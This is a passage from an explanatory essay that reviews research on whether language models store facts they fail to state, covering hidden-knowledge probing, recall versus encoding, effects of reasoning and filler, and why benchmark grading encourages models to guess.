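Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Inside-Out* that shows the difference between these senses. They asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

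| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Volvo Buses" | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| "Volvo" | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| "BMW Group" | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| "BMW engines" | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| "BMW" | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| "Stellantis" | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Greedy decoding gives "BMW", which has over three quarters of the probability. Among 1,000 samples, "Volvo" appeared but "Volvo Buses" never did. The model therefore meets the second sense of knowing the answer, although it could have copied "Volvo" from the question.

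To measure the third and fourth senses, Gekhman and colleagues pair every right answer with every wrong one and compute

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them orders three pairs correctly, for a K of 0.375. Ranking them by the model's responses when asked whether each is true orders five correctly, and ranking them by the probe's scores orders all eight.

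Although the probe ranks the answers perfectly, it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, and a 50% cut-off would reject all six answers.

### Answers ranked first but almost never written

Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for cases where a score based on internal activations gives a higher K than any score based on token probabilities. They looked for it in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 1,000 times at a temperature of 1. If the reference answer was not among the samples, they added it. They trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones the model could answer, so the labels did not supply the test answers.

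The probe had the highest K in all 12 combinations of model and question type. Its average lead over the best other score was 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. An answer with a probability of 0.003 would appear at least once in 1,000 samples 95% of the time, so most of these answers probably had lower probabilities than that. If such an answer were a single token, the usual plausibility constraint would exclude it whenever the top token had a probability above 0.03, and a contrastive method could then never select it.

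This is strong evidence that a model can hold information about an answer that sampling does not reveal. However, the added answers came from a database and the wrong ones came from the model, so a probe that scored unusual names higher in general could rank some of the added answers first. Adding wrong names that the model had also never sampled would test for this.

The practical gains were small. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for several ways of choosing among the 1,000 samples:

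| Choice | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, for comparison | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe's top answer | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Probe's top answer, with the correct one added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

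Picking the most probable sample needs no labels or second model, so its average gain of 1.1 points is fairly direct evidence that greedy decoding misses some facts. The probe added another 1.4 points. Gemma had the most hidden knowledge but gained the least from the probe, so a large gap in K does not mean a decoding method can recover the answers.

The bottom row is a poor measure of knowledge because a model guessing evenly among 300 record labels would name the right one at least once in 1,000 samples 96% of the time.

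### What a probe reads

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had found signs of the same gap in four Mistral and Llama 3 models. The signal was strongest at the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On TriviaQA, a probe at those tokens separated Mistral-7B-Instruct's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on logits or probabilities. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was smaller (0.83 against 0.79).

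A high AUROC does not show that a model has learned which answer is right. A probe reached 0.76 at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, so it could only have detected whether the model was likely to get that question right. K removes this advantage by comparing several answers to the same question.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and let a probe choose among them, which raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's accuracy on all three tasks tested. The gain was 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions. In one of these groups, the same wrong answer made up at least half of the samples for each question, and the right answer appeared at least once. Majority voting fails on nearly all such questions by definition, so almost any other rule would look good by comparison. The probe gained very little on questions the model usually answered correctly.

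The probes also transferred poorly between different kinds of task, rarely doing better than a simple logit score, though they transferred better between sets of factual questions. The activations therefore don't seem to contain a single general marker of truth.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, go further and argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something about the subject. They blocked attention to the subject's name in each prompt and measured how much the prediction changed. They called a wrong answer "associated" if it depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, and "unassociated" if it depended on the name less. One associated error is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that training text often mentions with him.

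On Llama 3 8B, detectors distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with only 0.48 to 0.69. "Seattle" is presumably an associated error, so a probe may be least useful for the kind of mistake that DoLa is meant to correct. Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated, but these were much more common for well-known subjects.

Some of this similarity comes from the sorting, which selects errors that resemble correct answers in their use of the name. Other interventions, on the representations of the subject and of the last token, gave the same pattern. The result does not contradict *Inside-Out*, because Cheang and colleagues compared answers to different questions, while *Inside-Out* ranked several answers to the same question.

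### A correct token without the fact

Even when a decoding method makes the correct token rank first, the model may show no other sign of having learned the fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) tested this on PopQA with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. It examined failures, defined as questions where the model did not rank the first token of the correct answer highest among words and numbers.

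They first tried to read the correct token from the middle layers with the logit lens, a version of the tuned lens and a trained probe. The correct token scored higher than the tokens of other answers of the same type in 23 to 43% of failures, depending on the model and the method. For a probe trained on random labels, the figure was 10 to 15%, so the signal is real. But all three methods agreed on only 10 to 16% of failures, so whether a model counts as having a fact in this sense depends heavily on the method.

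Ruscio and Thompson then raised the correct token's support in the final layer to the median level for the model's own correct answers, which made the token rank first in 83 to 92% of failures. Failures in which the logit lens had found the correct token earlier were no easier to repair, and they were 7 to 16 percentage points less likely to be repaired than other failures that had missed by a similar margin.

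Pushing a correct token to the top is therefore weak evidence that the model had learned the fact. Even after this edit, the full answer was correct in only 31 to 38% of cases. In PopQA, as in the invented one-token examples, the first token can be right while the rest of the name is wrong. The edit also uses the known answer, so it is not a practical decoding method.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence of stored facts. In 18 to 45 cases per model, one prompt layout produced the correct answer and another did not. Copying the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, about three quarters of the way through the layers, made the correct token score highest in 56 to 89% of cases. A state copied from a successful prompt about a different question had the same effect in at most 12%. The useful signal was specific to the fact, and the model had computed it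 from the question without outside information.

### Facts stored but not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate missing facts from inaccessible ones without looking inside the models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counts as encoded if the model, given the text that precedes it in the article, can either complete the sentence that states it or answer a question about it. A fact counts as known if the model correctly answers four questions without that text. If the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at a particular club, two questions are about where they played it and two are about which band played its first gig there. The model passes a question if more than half of its gradable responses are right.

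GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Written reasoning reduced the failures to 11 or 12%.

The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If the model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as encoded and 66% as known, even though the supporting text made no difference to its chances. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

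Comparisons between groups of facts are more convincing because they apply the same definitions to both groups. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Most models also had more trouble with reversed questions when they had to write the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list.

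Reasoning helped far more when the fact was encoded. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of facts that were not encoded.

These results cover relatively prominent facts and are less encouraging for smaller open models. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had not encoded 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter model had not encoded 23%. DoLa and similar methods work only on open models, so some of their failures will involve facts that the model has not encoded and that no decoding method can recover.

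*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean version of the original argument. It used models whose reasoning can be switched on or off, so both modes share the same weights. One experiment replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult short questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, the source of the questions in *Inside-Out*.

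The filler contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must draw on the weights. The extra computation accounts for at least part of the gain, because repeating "Let me think." helped more than including it once. Training may also have made the model perform better whenever reasoning is on.

Real reasoning helped more than filler. The researchers extracted a short list of related facts from the reasoning, removed statements that revealed the answer, and gave the model the list with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the improvement in the share of questions that the model answered correctly at least once across repeated samples. However, false facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

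Filler produces much larger gains on trivia than DoLa does, although the models and questions differ. Reranking tokens uses probabilities the model has already computed, whereas filler gives the model more computation before it answers. Some unstated facts may therefore be impossible to recover by any reranking of the initial probabilities. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that reasoning models don't, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training can improve this reasoning.

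### Missing facts and rewards for guessing

Some facts are not in the weights. A decoding method that uses only the model computes its output from the question, the weights and perhaps some random numbers. If the model has learned nothing about a person's birthday, none of these contains information about the date, so the method will pick the right one in about 1 of 365 cases. For other questions, a method might guess right more often by favouring common answers.

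Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a lower limit on such errors for base models. It applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If s is a fifth and N is ten million, the limit is about 15% minus δ. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier bound of this type.

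Decoding can get below this limit by changing the calibration. But if the model never learned a fact, it has to abstain to avoid an error. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to everything else.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing because most tests reward it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

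Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when c is greater than t. In the Washington State example, a model that gave "Seattle" a well-calibrated probability of 0.50 would expect half a point for that answer under ordinary grading. With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points, so the expected score is −1 and the model should abstain.

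A decoding method could apply this rule by raising the score of a refusal whenever the model's confidence falls below t. This would raise the model's truth score on TruthfulQA and lower its score under TriviaQA's usual grading, although the facts stored in the model would not change. The method would need a reliable estimate of confidence, and it would not filter out a misconception that the model generates with near certainty.
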